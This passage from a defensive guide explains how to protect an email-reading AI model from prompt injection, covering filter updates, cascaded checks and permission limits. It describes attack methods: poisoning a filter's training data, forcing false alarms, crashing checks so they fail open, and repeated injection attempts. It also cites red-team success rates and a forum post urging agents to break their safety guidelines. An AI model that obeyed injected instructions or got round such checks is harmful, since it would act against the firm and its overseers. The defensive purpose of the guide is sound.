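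The harmless variants in step 3 keep the classifier from flagging messages just for their subject. Step 5 needs old attacks because attackers can reuse them and because fixing one gap can open another.

Problems take time to detect in a small release. If the new version handles 5% of the firm's mail, it checks about 495 harmless messages a day. At a false alarm rate of 1%, it would flag about 5 of them, and at 2% about 10. Daily counts this small vary by two or three either way, so one day's count is rarely enough to tell the two rates apart. After four days the difference is clear, at about 20 against 40. Running the new version on all mail without letting it block anything is faster, since one day gives about 99 against 198. But nobody complains about a message that was never held back, so staff would have to read the flagged mail to know which flags were wrong.

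While the new version of the filter handles 5% of mail, the other 95% still goes through the old version, which misses the attack. The firm should therefore add a temporary blocklist entry that covers all mail during the release. The entry also gives some protection if the firm has to switch back to the old version.

### Entries, prompts and retraining

The three kinds of change in step 4 differ greatly in speed, and retraining is the slowest. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the security company Sangfor used to need a few days to two weeks to prepare its classifier for a new threat. An automated process has cut this to about a day. The other times in the table are rough estimates for a small firm.

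| Change | Time needed | What it can catch | What it may break |
|---|---|---|---|
| List entry | Minutes | Copies and, with embeddings, close paraphrases | Harmless mail that quotes or resembles the attack |
| Judge's prompt | Hours, mostly for testing | Anything that fits the new description | Verdicts on unrelated mail, and the old threshold |
| Retrained classifier | A day to two weeks | Messages that share features with the new examples | Detection of older attacks, and harmless mail that shares their wording |

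A hash takes effect at once, while an entry with its own threshold takes a little longer to prepare. A mistake in either affects only messages that match the new entry.

Rewriting a prompt is nearly as quick, and the LLMail-Inject organisers rewrote their judge's prompt using attacks it had missed. But the whole prompt affects the judge's decision on every message, so a new sentence about false system notices might also make it more likely to flag genuine password reminders, or slightly raise all its scores. The operator should rerun the full test set after changing even one sentence.

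Retraining changes all of a classifier's trainable weights, so its side effects are the hardest to predict. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) notes that classifiers already flag many legitimate questions about attacks. A firm that retrains on new injections should therefore test the filter on its security newsletters again, even if the previous version handled them well.

These options work best in sequence. The firm can block exact copies within minutes, adjust the judge the same day, and retrain the classifier later in the week. Once the retrained classifier reliably catches the attack, the firm can remove the temporary block on exact copies.

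### Learning from one example

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, asked how much a filter can learn from a handful of successful jailbreaks. They used six published attack methods, some of which encode a harmful request or spread it over several turns of conversation. For each method, the defence received one or a few examples. A language model then wrote 1,000 variants that imitated the examples but asked for other harmful things. The researchers compared five ways of using this material:

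| Defence | What it does with the examples and variants |
|---|---|
| Regular expressions | A language model writes patterns and refines them until they match the attacks but few harmless prompts |
| Embedding classifier | Trains a logistic regression on embeddings of attacks and harmless prompts |
| Guard with examples | Adds the five most similar known attacks to the prompt of a language model that checks inputs |
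| Fine-tuned guard | Retrains that checking model on attacks and harmless prompts |
| Defensive suffix | Adds text to each user's prompt, meant to neutralise the attack |

The fine-tuned guard did best. With one example of each attack method, it reduced the attack success rate by 99.6% on new attacks of the same form and by 93.6% on unseen variants, averaged over three protected models. Regular expressions also did well on attacks of the same form, reducing their success rate by more than 93%, but both they and the embedding classifier lost much more of their effect on the unseen variants.

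The variants written by the language model helped the fine-tuned guard most. Averaged over familiar forms and unseen variants, attacks on it succeeded about 12% of the time without them and about 1.3% with 1,000 variants per method. For regular expressions and the embedding classifier, attack success rates fell by roughly half. Using a more capable model to write the variants helped the fine-tuned guard but did little for the other defences.

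The unseen variants were still related to attacks the filter had learned from. For example, one method hid requests in a simple cipher during training and in Morse code during the test. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether learning about ciphers helps against an unrelated method, such as a false appeal to ethics. Hawkins and colleagues' test, which left out a whole type of jailbreak, comes closer to answering that question.

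All five defences made the system refuse more harmless prompts, though Peng and colleagues considered the increase acceptable. The fine-tuned guard added the fewest refusals, but its harmless training prompts came from WildChat, the same collection as the harmless test prompts. The researchers acknowledge that this probably made the guard better suited to that collection. It could therefore produce more false alarms on business email.

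Rapid response also depends on someone discovering the first successful attack, and it doesn't protect the first victim. Peng and colleagues conclude that it works best when each failure does little harm, because the defender then has time to learn. This condition holds for an assistant that occasionally repeats an advertisement, but not for one that can send a customer list to a thief in a single email.

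### Filters that update themselves

Labelling is the most expensive part of the cycle, so Piet and colleagues tried doing it without people. Each week, their detector labelled the new prompts and retrained on those labels. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, a detector trained only on the first month missed about 4% of jailbreaks. The self-labelling version missed 0.3%, the same as one retrained on correct labels.

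This worked because most new jailbreaks resembled earlier ones closely enough for the current detector to recognise them. If the detector labels a completely new kind of jailbreak harmless, retraining on that label reinforces the mistake. Piet and colleagues accept that the method depends on attacks changing slowly, and they assumed that attackers would not try to evade the detector. The 76 recurring texts in their data also made self-labelling easier than it would be against an attacker who rewrites every message.

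To find new kinds of jailbreak, they built a separate monitor that checks effects instead of wording. When a model gives a harmful answer, the monitor replaces the harmful request with each of ten others, keeping the surrounding text the same. If the answers cover at least five kinds of harm, it reports a jailbreak. The monitor missed 4.1% of jailbreaks at a false alarm rate of 1%, compared with 0.2% for the self-labelling detector, but it found some unfamiliar attacks that the detector had missed. The firm could use the same approach by opening suspicious emails in a copy of its assistant that has only simulated tools, and recording what the copy tries to do.

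*AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that detects unfamiliar prompts by measuring how far a prompt's internal representation lies from those of its ordinary training prompts. It treats the most distant ones as possible new attacks and updates itself on them one at a time. Across ten types of jailbreak, it reached its best detection rate after a median of two updates, although the hardest type took 38.

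That speed may partly reflect an easy test. The updates used only jailbreaks that the filter had correctly identified as unfamiliar, so no unusual but harmless prompts entered the training data by mistake. The detection test also contained no harmless prompts in the style of the attacks, so a filter that learned to block everything in Base64, including a customer's legitimate attachment, would have scored perfectly.

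Yang and colleagues also measured forgetting, which is a loss of accuracy on older material after an update. They used the F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

Two versions of the filter were trained only on the new attacks. The version that updated a small set of added weights scored an F1 of 85% on ordinary prompts, while the version that updated the entire model scored 80%. Small updates seem to work better when trained only on new attacks, but retraining a whole model need not cause forgetting if the training data also include the old examples.

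Ming and colleagues' system at Sangfor works that way. It has run in production since April 2026, and each round follows a fixed procedure:

1. Staff confirm that the current filter has a gap, and supply at least 30 examples with a description.
2. Language models write about 4,000 training messages, half harmful and half harmless. For a new subject, every harmless message is a close counterpart of the harmful ones, such as a request for information that discourages gambling.
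3. A checking step sends malformed or wrongly labelled messages back for repair.
4. The current filter grades each message eight times. The system keeps every message on which the filter makes a mistake or seems unsure, and a smaller share of those it finds easy.
5. A new filter with 1.7 billion parameters trains from the original base model on everything kept from this round and all earlier ones.
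6. The system releases the new filter if its F1 on the new threat is at least 95% and no earlier threat has lost more than 5 percentage points. If the new threat scores below 90%, the system writes new training data. In other cases, it tries a further stage of training. After two failures, a person takes over.

Leaving the easy messages out of step 4 and training on only the difficult ones lowered F1 by 8 to 9 points in two tests, because the difficult messages mostly had one label and made the filter overcorrect. With easy messages included in the right proportion, the filter did about as well as one trained on the full batch, while using 31% to 44% fewer new examples.

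Between April and June 2026, the system closed 14 of 15 new gaps. The exception was an attack in a language for which the models could not write good training data. Each round took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours by hand. Accuracy on earlier threats also stayed high. For the first threat, harmful requests rewritten in classical Chinese, the F1 score was 96.7% after its own round and 96.2% five rounds later.

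A single score can hide whether a filter is missing harmful messages or flagging harmless ones. Before its update, Sangfor's filter had an F1 of 84% on role-play prompts, although it flagged 67% of the harmless ones along with 97% of the harmful ones. On gambling, it missed 57% of harmful requests. After the updates, it detected at least 97% of the harmful messages on both subjects, with false alarm rates below 2%. Even that rate would mean flagging more than 100 harmless emails a day in the firm's mailbox, so a release rule should set separate limits for misses and false alarms.

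Another weakness of the release rule is that it compares each version only with the previous one, so the score for an old threat could fall by up to 5 points in every round. Sangfor's results show no such decline, but comparing each version with the best earlier score would prevent it.

Ming and colleagues also tested AdaptiveGuard's method on their six main threats. It performed almost as well as their own system on some of the disguised jailbreaks but reached an F1 of only 19% on misinformation about territorial claims. Those prompts were worded like ordinary ones, so its detector never flagged them as unfamiliar. A request to forward invoices would probably escape notice for the same reason. Sangfor's search for new subjects compares meanings instead, but it alerts staff only when at least 30 unusual messages form a cluster, so a thief's one careful email to one firm would never trigger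 it.

These results come from the people who built the system. They also appear to have published the same scores they used to decide whether to release a version, which could make the published scores slightly too high. The 16 to 24 hours don't include the time an attack goes unnoticed before staff have their 30 examples, or the final review before release.

### Misses that nobody reports

Every update described so far begins with a known gap. *From reactive to proactive* (2026), by the internet security company Cloudflare, explains why known gaps can be misleading. During the Second World War, engineers wanted to reinforce bombers where the returning planes had the most bullet holes. The mathematician Abraham Wald pointed out that those planes had survived their damage, so the weak points were where the missing planes had been hit. A spam filter's developers face a similar problem when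 they learn about misses only from users, because they see only the attacks that somebody noticed and reported.

Unreported misses can greatly inflate the measured detection rate. If the firm's filter catches 90 of the day's 100 hostile messages and users report 2 of the 10 it misses, the measured rate is 90 / 92, or 98%, while the real rate is 90%. Users are also more likely to report clumsy attacks, since a skilful one may leave no sign that anything went wrong. An agent makes attacks even harder to notice because it may read and act on an email that its user never opens.

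Cloudflare used language models to tag unwanted emails by theme and tactic across all its customers. The tags showed that many phishing emails were disguised as sales offers. The company collected examples of these, including borderline ones, and trained a small model to detect them. It combines this model's score with other evidence, such as the sender's reputation and the links in the message. Users reported an average of 965 missed emails of this kind a day in the third quarter of 2025 and 769 a day in the fourth, a fall of about 20%. Cloudflare says the number then fell by two thirds in early 2026.

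The trend is encouraging, but it is based on user reports, which Cloudflare calls an incomplete measure. The number of reports would also fall if attackers sent fewer such emails or wrote more convincing ones. Cloudflare doesn't give the total volume, the false alarm rate or a comparison with customers who did not have the new model.

The firm can estimate how many attacks its filter missed, including those nobody reported, by comparing two independent sources. Suppose users report 60 missed attacks in a month. An auditor who hasn't seen those reports checks a share of the delivered mail and finds 50 missed attacks, 10 of which users had also reported. The audit found one in six of the attacks that users reported. If it found the same share of all missed attacks, the total is 50 × 6 = 300. The true number is probably higher, because users and auditors both find conspicuous attacks more easily,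 which inflates the overlap.

### Poisoned training data

If a filter learns from incoming messages, anyone who can send it a message has some influence over it. In a poisoning attack, someone sends messages to change what the filter learns. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) distinguishes attempts to get spam delivered from attempts to turn innocent words into signs of spam. The second kind works even if the filter blocks every message the attacker sends, because the filter then trains on those messages as spam.

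A few messages can be enough to change how a naive Bayes filter treats a word. If the filter trains on 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate emails, and a customer's name appears in 5 of the spam emails and 20 of the legitimate ones, the name's ratio is 0.1% / 0.4% = 0.25, so it counts as evidence of legitimate mail. Adding 100 spam emails that contain the name, equal to 1% of the original collection, raises the ratio to (105 / 5,100) / 0.4%, or about 5, which makes the name evidence of spam. The ratios of common words change much less, because those words already appear in many emails of both kinds.

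Virus Bulletin describes an experiment from 2004 in which Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common English words to the spam used to train and test a filter. In one test, the filter's precision fell from 84% to 67%, so the share of flagged messages that were harmless rose from 16% to 33%. In another, precision fell from 94% to 84%.

The effect was greater in a 2008 study by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. They attacked SpamBayes, a popular filter that scored individual words. When they controlled 1% of its training messages, it misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. But the attack emails were so long that a simple length limit would have weakened the attack. At 2% of the training messages, they contained more than six times as many words as the rest of the training set.

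Nelson and colleagues also tried to make the filter block one particular email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. They added 300 attack emails to a training set of 5,000 and, knowing only 30% of the words in each target email, changed the filter's verdict on 60% of the targets. This rate is approximate because there were only 20 targets. The attack had little effect on other mail, so it is much harder to notice than one that causes a general rise in false alarms.

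Newer filters are also vulnerable to poisoned training data. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested a language model that learns from new jailbreaks, as in Rapid Response. They found that poisoning 1% of its training data could make it wrongly flag up to 100% of a chosen kind of harmless prompt or miss up to 96% of harmful requests.

### Making the filter block legitimate messages

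An attacker can also cause false alarms without changing the training data. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) describes attacks that add text to a legitimate user's request so that the safeguard rejects it. Inspecting the user's software and settings can reveal the added text, but the user may see only that the service has stopped working. The paper recommends testing safeguards for false alarms as well as missed attacks.

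An outsider might join a conversation about a contract in the firm's mailbox and include wording that the filter blocks. If every later reply quotes that wording, the filter may hold the entire conversation. Checking new text separately from quoted text would limit the damage, as long as the filter still prevents the assistant from acting on the quoted text. A forged email could also harm a customer's reputation score, so the firm should count a bad message against a sender only if the message passed authentication.

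People can also misuse complaints to block legitimate mail. Where one filter serves many organisations, somebody could open an account and report a rival's newsletters as attacks. If the provider automatically blocked every reported sender, none of those organisations would receive the rival's mail.

Some attackers cause false alarms to make people give up on the filter. If the filter blocks enough legitimate mail, the operator may raise the threshold or switch the filter off, which lets ordinary attacks through. An operator who sees a sudden rise in false alarms should find the cause before loosening the filter.

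### Protecting the update process

Trusted labels are the main defence. User reports and the filter's own verdicts should be used to choose messages for review, not to label them. Ming and colleagues have a person confirm each new threat in their otherwise automatic cycle, partly because this makes the process harder to poison. Two hours of checking per round is little work compared with finding and removing bad examples later. But correct labels are not always enough. Nelson and colleagues' attack emails were in fact spam, and the harm came from the other words in them.

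The firm should therefore also limit how many training messages any one sender can contribute. An attacker needs 40 messages to make up 1% of a batch of 4,000, which takes at least 20 addresses if each can supply no more than 2. Counting near-duplicates as one message makes the attack harder still. The limit has to apply before the system generates variants. If the system expands 30 examples evenly into 4,000 messages, each example accounts for about 133, or 3% of the batch, so a single bad one could exceed the 1% that did so much damage in the poisoning experiments.

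Huang and colleagues tested two ways of protecting the step that writes variants. The first used a language model to screen the examples beforehand, which missed 10.3% of the poisoned ones and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. The second, writing the variants with a model trained to resist prompt injection, worked better in their one test, reducing false alarms on the targeted subject from 98% to zero. But the attacks followed fixed templates, and the researchers expect adaptive attacks to work better.

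Another defence is to measure how each message affects the filter. Nelson and colleagues trained small versions of SpamBayes with and without a given message and compared their mistakes on 50 other emails. Each broad attack email made the filter misjudge at least 6.8 more legitimate emails on average, while ordinary spam caused at most 4.4 extra mistakes. A cut-off between the two caught every broad attack without rejecting any ordinary spam. The method could not detect attacks on a single future email, because the 50 emails included nothing like it.

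Recalculating the thresholds after each round of training stopped legitimate mail from ending up in the spam folder, but it moved almost all spam into the "unsure" category, where people would have to sort it by hand.

A fixed set of regression tests can catch some of the targeted attacks. The firm can keep examples of messages it knows it must not lose, including customers' orders, the accountant's requests and bids for contracts, and require every new version of the filter to let them through. It needs to check the results for each group separately, because an average hides failures in small groups. If bids make up 0.5% of harmless mail, a filter that blocks all of them raises the overall false alarm rate by only half a percentage point, or about 50 messages a day.

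Somebody has to add new test cases as the firm's business changes, but an automatic process should not choose them from incoming mail. An attacker who got his own messages into the test set as harmless examples would make the firm reject any version of the filter that caught them.

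## Combining the checks: order, cost and failure handling

Every check misses some hostile messages, so operators usually run several in sequence. In a cascade, checks that need little computation examine every message, and those that need more examine only the messages that remain. The large cloud companies all sell layered filters of this kind, according to *Building Model Armor*, a developer tutorial from indepth.dev.

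### Why cheap checks come first

Suppose one check costs *c* per message and removes a share *r* of the messages it sees, while another costs *C* and removes a share *R*. Starting with the first check costs *c* + (1 − *r*) × *C* per message, and starting with the other costs *C* + (1 − *R*) × *c*. The first order is cheaper when

*r* / *c* > *R* / *C*

The operator should therefore start with the check that removes the most messages per dollar. A language model judge at $3 per million tokens costs about $2.55 per thousand emails of 850 tokens each, and it might remove 1% of them. A word-based spam filter might cost a cent per thousand and remove 29%. For the firm's 10,000 daily messages, the two checks together cost about $18 if the spam filter runs first and about $26 if the judge runs first.

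If every check can reject a message and always gives the same verdict on it, their order affects the cost of running them but not which messages get through. Decoding the message and removing invisible characters must still come before the checks that read the text, whatever this preparation costs.

### Why filtering comes before ranking

Ranking should wait until the security checks have finished. A language model that scores urgency has to read the message, so ranking first would expose the model to every attack in the mailbox and waste computation on spam.

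Ranking can favour attacks, because effective attacks, like important messages, are written to get a response. Zhang and colleagues conclude that Moltbook's ranking system amplified adversarial posts. One post that urged agents to question and break their safety guidelines had a score of 719,000 and 3,457 comments. The data covered only about 27,000 agents, so repeated or automated voting may have produced much of that score. An agent that read only the top of the list would have seen this post before most harmless ones.

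### 10,000 messages through three checks

Suppose the firm receives 6,900 wanted messages, 3,000 spam messages and 100 hostile ones in a day. The rates in this example are invented, and the blocklist raises no false alarms.

1. The spam filter removes 2,850 spam messages, 40 hostile messages and 7 wanted ones.
2. The blocklist catches 30 of the 60 hostile messages that remain.
3. The classifier catches 24 of the last 30 and wrongly flags 1% of everything else, or about 70 messages.

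| | Wanted | Spam | Hostile | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On arrival | 6,900 | 3,000 | 100 | 10,000 |
| After the spam filter | 6,893 | 150 | 60 | 7,103 |
| After the blocklist | 6,893 | 150 | 30 | 7,073 |
| After the classifier | about 6,824 | about 149 | 6 | about 6,979 |

Together the checks stop 94% of the hostile messages, although no single check catches more than 80% of those that reach it. The checks also withhold about 76 messages that the firm wanted, and the classifier accounts for 69 of them.

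The 94% is correct only if the assistant can't search the junk folder. If it can, it can still read the 40 hostile messages there, which exposes it to 46 hostile messages instead of 6. The firm can block the assistant's access to the folder, or run the remaining checks on a junk message before the assistant opens it.

### When the checks miss the same messages

The six misses come from multiplying the three miss rates: 60% × 50% × 20% = 6%. This works only if each rate applies to the messages that the earlier checks let through. Developers usually measure a classifier on a whole test set, which includes many attacks that a blocklist would already have caught.

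Suppose the classifier could catch 42 of the 60 hostile messages that get past the spam filter, a detection rate of 70%. If those 42 include all 30 that the blocklist catches, the classifier catches only 12 of the 30 that the blocklist misses, a detection rate of 40%. The remaining 18 hostile messages reach the assistant, three times as many as before.

The checks are likely to miss some of the same attacks, because blocklists and training sets often draw on the same public collections, and an unusual attack will be missing from both. Attackers can also look for messages that pass every check, as the best LLMail-Inject teams did when they beat four combined defences.

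The protected model is a further check, since it resists many attacks without help. A filter adds little if it mostly catches messages that the model would have ignored. Anthropic has published figures for its browser agent that show how much this matters. An adaptive attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment, and Anthropic counted the share of attacks that worked:

| Model | No added safeguards | Older safeguards | Improved safeguards |
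|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The older safeguards lowered the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.5 only from 8.0% to 7.6%, a difference that could easily be chance with 2,200 to 3,200 attempts behind each figure. The improved safeguards reduced successful attacks by 80% to 86% on all four models. This reduction is more useful to an operator than a filter's detection rate on its own, because it excludes attacks that the model would have resisted anyway.

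The firm can measure this similarly by running all its checks on the same labelled messages and counting the attacks that only one check catches. It could probably drop any check that is never the only one to catch an attack. Checks that use different information, such as the sender's history, are more likely to catch attacks that the others miss.

### Sending only doubtful messages to the expensive check

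In the firm's pipeline, every message that passes one check goes on to the next. The firm can save more by sending the judge only the messages that a cheap classifier flags as suspicious. Suppose the classifier flags 10% of the 7,043 harmless messages left after the blocklist and 95% of the hostile ones. The judge then processes about 730 messages a day for less than $2. Anthropic made its weapons classifiers far cheaper in a similar way, using a probe that sent only 5.5% of traffic to a second stage.

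This arrangement lowers the false alarm rate but also catches fewer attacks. If the classifier sends 10% of harmless messages to the judge, and the judge wrongly flags 5% of those, the overall false alarm rate is 10% × 5% = 0.5%. If the classifier sends 95% of hostile messages to the judge, and the judge catches 90% of those, the two stages together catch 95% × 90% ≈ 86%. The judge can't catch attacks the classifier misses, so the classifier needs a low threshold, even though this sends many harmless messages to the judge.

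An operator can also set two thresholds on one score, blocking the messages that score highest, admitting those that score lowest and rechecking the rest. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 2026) tested this with Jev, a decision model that answers a developer's question with a probability. Jev protected a small chatbot model with 1.5 billion parameters. The test used 720 prompts labelled harmful (520 from the AdvBench collection and 200 from XSTest) and 250 harmless XSTest prompts worded like harmful ones.

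They compared two setups with the unprotected model:

- **Input only:** Jev blocked any prompt with a score of at least 0.50.
- **Tiers:** Jev blocked prompts with a score of at least 0.90 and admitted those below 0.30. For scores in between, the chatbot wrote an answer, and Jev blocked the answer if it scored at least 0.50.

Cognetti and Krishnamachari also looked for better thresholds afterwards, using the same prompts:

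| Setup | Harmful-labelled prompts answered, of 720 | Harmless prompts unanswered, of 250 | Answers Jev had to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 527 | 3 | 0 |
| Input only, threshold 0.50 | 17 | 27 | 0 |
| Tiers, thresholds 0.30 and 0.90 | 40 | 10 | 79 |
| Input only, threshold 0.765 | about 33 | 10 | 0 |
| Tiers, adjusted thresholds | about 28 | 10 | about 29 |

With the 0.50 threshold, Jev blocked 24 harmless prompts at the input. The program that detects refusals counted the other 3 as refused by the chatbot, but in one case the chatbot had given a harmless answer. The tiers left far fewer harmless prompts unanswered but let through more prompts labelled harmful.

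Most of the improvement came from the higher threshold for blocking rather than the extra review. Raising the single threshold to 0.765 also left 10 harmless prompts unanswered, and it let through fewer harmful-labelled ones than the original tiers did. Adjusting the tiers gave them a small advantage again, but it disappeared on new prompts. When the researchers chose thresholds on 60% of the data and tested them on the rest, the two setups performed equally well, and the chosen tiers used no answer review. Both left 14% of the harmless test prompts unanswered, above the 10% limit the researchers had set when choosing the thresholds. The test included about 100 harmless prompts, so a few difficult ones could account for the difference.

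The review was not very selective. It blocked 7 of 36 answers to harmful-labelled prompts and 6 of 43 answers to harmless ones. Some of the 29 answers to harmful-labelled prompts that it released may have been harmless, because a weak chatbot can give a useless answer to a dangerous question. One of the researchers read the 13 blocked answers and judged 7 harmful and 6 safe.

Jev read each answer without the prompt, so it had little context for judging the answer's purpose. It also used the same model for both checks, which makes shared mistakes likely. A question about the best way to choke an opponent in judo scored 0.88 and its answer scored 0.80, so both setups blocked it. For a doubtful email, the firm would probably learn more from the sender's records, or from opening the email in a copy of the assistant with simulated tools, than from running a similar model on the same text.

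The study did not measure latency or cost, and it used no adaptive attacks. Most of the harmful prompts were easy to recognise. Those from AdvBench had an average score of 0.98, compared with 0.87 for the harmful XSTest prompts. The original tiers let through 3 of the 520 AdvBench prompts and 37 of the 200 harmful XSTest prompts. Attacks on an email assistant tend to be less obvious than the prompts in either set.

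### When a check fails

A check will eventually crash, time out or return an unreadable result. The operator has to decide in advance whether messages then pass without the check (failing open) or wait until it works again (failing closed).

Rapidflare, which provides agents for companies such as semiconductor makers, says its filter lets a query through if the safety check hits an error or times out. This may be reasonable for an agent that only answers questions about products, because a missed attack can do little damage and an outage would annoy every customer.

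At the invented rates above, about 295 messages an hour reach the firm's classifier, which normally catches one hostile message among them. If the classifier is down for an hour, failing open lets in one extra attack on average, while failing closed delays about 293 harmless messages by up to an hour. Holding the messages is better if the attack would do more harm than all those delays. That is likely if the assistant can send invoices to strangers, but much less likely if it can only write summaries.

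Attackers may also cause the failure. If the filter fails open, a sender who can crash the classifier with an enormous attachment could get an attack through. If one message causes an error while others pass normally, the firm should quarantine that message, even if it lets messages through during a general outage. It should also quarantine anything a check can't read, such as an encrypted attachment.

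The software must also distinguish a missing verdict from a verdict of "safe". If the program only searches the judge's reply for the word "unsafe", it will treat a reply that was cut off before that word as approval. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* recommends an explicit failed status and human review when missing or contradictory results can't be repaired automatically. The article concerns laboratories, but the same rule would suit a mail filter.

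The firm can still offer partial service during an outage. The assistant could continue to work on the user's own requests and on calendar entries it has already checked, while new mail from outside waits. Or it could summarise unchecked mail with all its other tools switched off, although the summary itself might be misleading. *A Bidirectional LLM Firewall*, a discussion on a developers' forum, suggests switching to a safer mode when a detector is down and limiting retries. If the 295 messages that accumulate in an hour are each retried every ten seconds, the classifier receives about 30 requests a second instead of the usual one every 12 seconds, which could crash it again as soon as it restarts.

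### Who reviews the quarantine

In the example, the classifier quarantines 94 messages a day, of which 24 are hostile. Reviewing them at a minute each takes about an hour and a half. If the classifier overlaps heavily with the blocklist, the reviewer has 82 messages to read and only 12 are hostile, so almost the same work prevents half as many attacks.

Nobody could review the junk folder in the same way, because it gains 2,897 messages a day and only 7 of them are wanted. A random sample of 100 would usually contain none of the wanted ones. The firm is more likely to find them when a customer calls or an employee searches for a missing email.

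The intended recipient of a quarantined message often knows best whether it was expected, but an attacker may have written it to deceive that person, who could then release it. Security staff are better at recognising attacks, though they may not know whether a supplier really has changed its bank, and giving them access to everyone's mail raises privacy concerns. A sensible policy is to let users release newsletters and other low-risk mail, and to require a second person to approve the release of messages about payments, passwords or confidential files.

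The assistant should not be able to release messages from its own quarantine. Otherwise, an attacker whose first email got through could have the assistant release the rest. Nor should the assistant be able to change the filter's settings. Slack lets only a workspace's owners and administrators adjust the content safety filters for its AI features. They can choose maximum, default or none, partly so that the filters don't block legitimate uses such as searching for security information. But with only three levels, an administrator who turns the filters off for the security team also turns off the filters' protection against prompt attacks, although Slack's other guardrails remain.

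The firm also needs a rule for messages that nobody reviews in time. Releasing them automatically after a day would let an attacker through whenever staff were busy or on holiday. It is safer to alert a second reviewer and tell the sender that the message is delayed. If every delay notice is the same, an attacker learns little about which check stopped the email. Reviewers can start with the messages whose delay would do the most harm, using the urgency scores that also order the assistant's queue.

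### Repeated attempts

If each attempt has a probability *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

In the example, 6% of hostile messages reach the assistant. If it obeys one in sixty of those, each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success. The attacker's chance of succeeding at least once is then 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ = 9.5% over 100 attempts and 63% over 1,000. If the checks overlap and 18% of hostile messages get through, the chance over 100 attempts rises to 26%.

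Published tests show that real attempts are not independent. Most of these figures come from the security company Gray Swan or from system cards, the reports Anthropic issues with new models.

| Test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Prediction if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 | 38% |
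| Claude Opus 4.6 using a graphical interface, without safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% by the 200th | almost 100% |

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the figures for Opus 4.5. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, and VentureBeat reports those for Opus 4.6.

In every row, repeated attempts succeeded less often than the formula predicts. One likely reason is that some situations are much easier to attack than others. Suppose 63% of the situations in the Opus 4.5 test were vulnerable, with a 7.5% chance of success per attempt, and the other 37% were completely safe. The success rate would be 4.7% after one attempt, 34% after 10 and 63% after 100, almost exactly as reported. Other explanations could fit these three numbers just as well. But if this one is roughly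 right, an attacker would almost certainly succeed within 100 attempts against a firm with a vulnerable setup, and the 63% average would not match any individual firm's risk.

Anthropic reports that 1.4% of individual attacks worked against Opus 4.5 with improved browser safeguards. This is not the success rate after all 100 attempts that the attacker had in each environment. If the attacks had been independent, an attacker with 100 attempts would have had a 76% chance of at least one success. The true figure is probably lower, for the same reason as in the table, but Anthropic's chart doesn't give it.

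Newer models do better. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, compared with 16.5% against Muse Spark, the most robust model from another company. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives a rate of 5.5% for Opus 5's predecessor, Opus 4.8, and reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. That result is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%.

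Results also depend heavily on the agent's tools and on the attacker. In a coding environment, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts. VentureBeat reports that 7.03% of single attempts succeeded against the later Opus 4.8 in coding, or 2.09% with safeguards. The attacks may have been better, so the later model isn't necessarily weaker. An operator should look for results from a setting like its own and check how many attempts the attacker was allowed.

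A test usually lets the attacker keep trying after a failure, but a firm can stop him. Most failed attempts in the example leave a flagged message behind. If the firm quarantines everything from a sender after three flagged messages, that sender gets little more than three attempts, and the chance of success falls from 9.5% to about 0.3%. The attacker can switch to new addresses, so the firm should also link messages by features that stay the same, such as near-duplicate text or the address the invoices are supposed to go to.

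### Limiting what the agent can do

If six hostile messages a day reach the assistant and it obeys one in sixty, an attack succeeds about every ten days, or 36 times a year. At 18 messages a day, about 110 attacks succeed each year. The damage depends on what the assistant can do.

*Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* warns that an agent with excessive functionality, permissions or autonomy can do serious damage when it malfunctions. For the firm's assistant, excessive functionality might be a tool for running code, which it doesn't need to sort mail. Access to every employee's mailbox would be an excessive permission, and sending mail to new addresses without approval would be excessive autonomy.

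The mail server or another program outside the model has to enforce the limits, because an injection may cause the model to disregard limits written in its instructions. If the server lets the assistant write only to addresses in the firm's records, it will block invoices to a thief's new address, even if every filter has missed the thief's email and the model has followed its instructions. This also works against new attacks, because the server checks the recipient and doesn't need to recognise the attack.

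Such a limit still has gaps. A thief who controls a supplier's real account has an approved address. An assistant that can open web pages might also leak data in the URLs it requests. Browser agents are especially hard to confine because, as Anthropic points out, they can fill in forms, click buttons and download files as well as visit sites.

The firm can reduce the risk further by splitting the work between two models. The first reads mail from strangers and has no tools. It can pass only fixed fields, such as an order number, a date and an amount, to the second model, which can send mail. An injection could still make the first model pass on a false amount, but it could not send a written instruction to the second. The drawback is that the assistant can't handle requests that don't fit the fields.

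Asking for approval keeps the assistant more useful, provided it doesn't ask too often. A user who has to approve every calendar entry will soon approve everything without reading it. The firm could require approval only for actions that are hard to reverse, and have the server show the actual recipient and attachment rather than the assistant's description of them.

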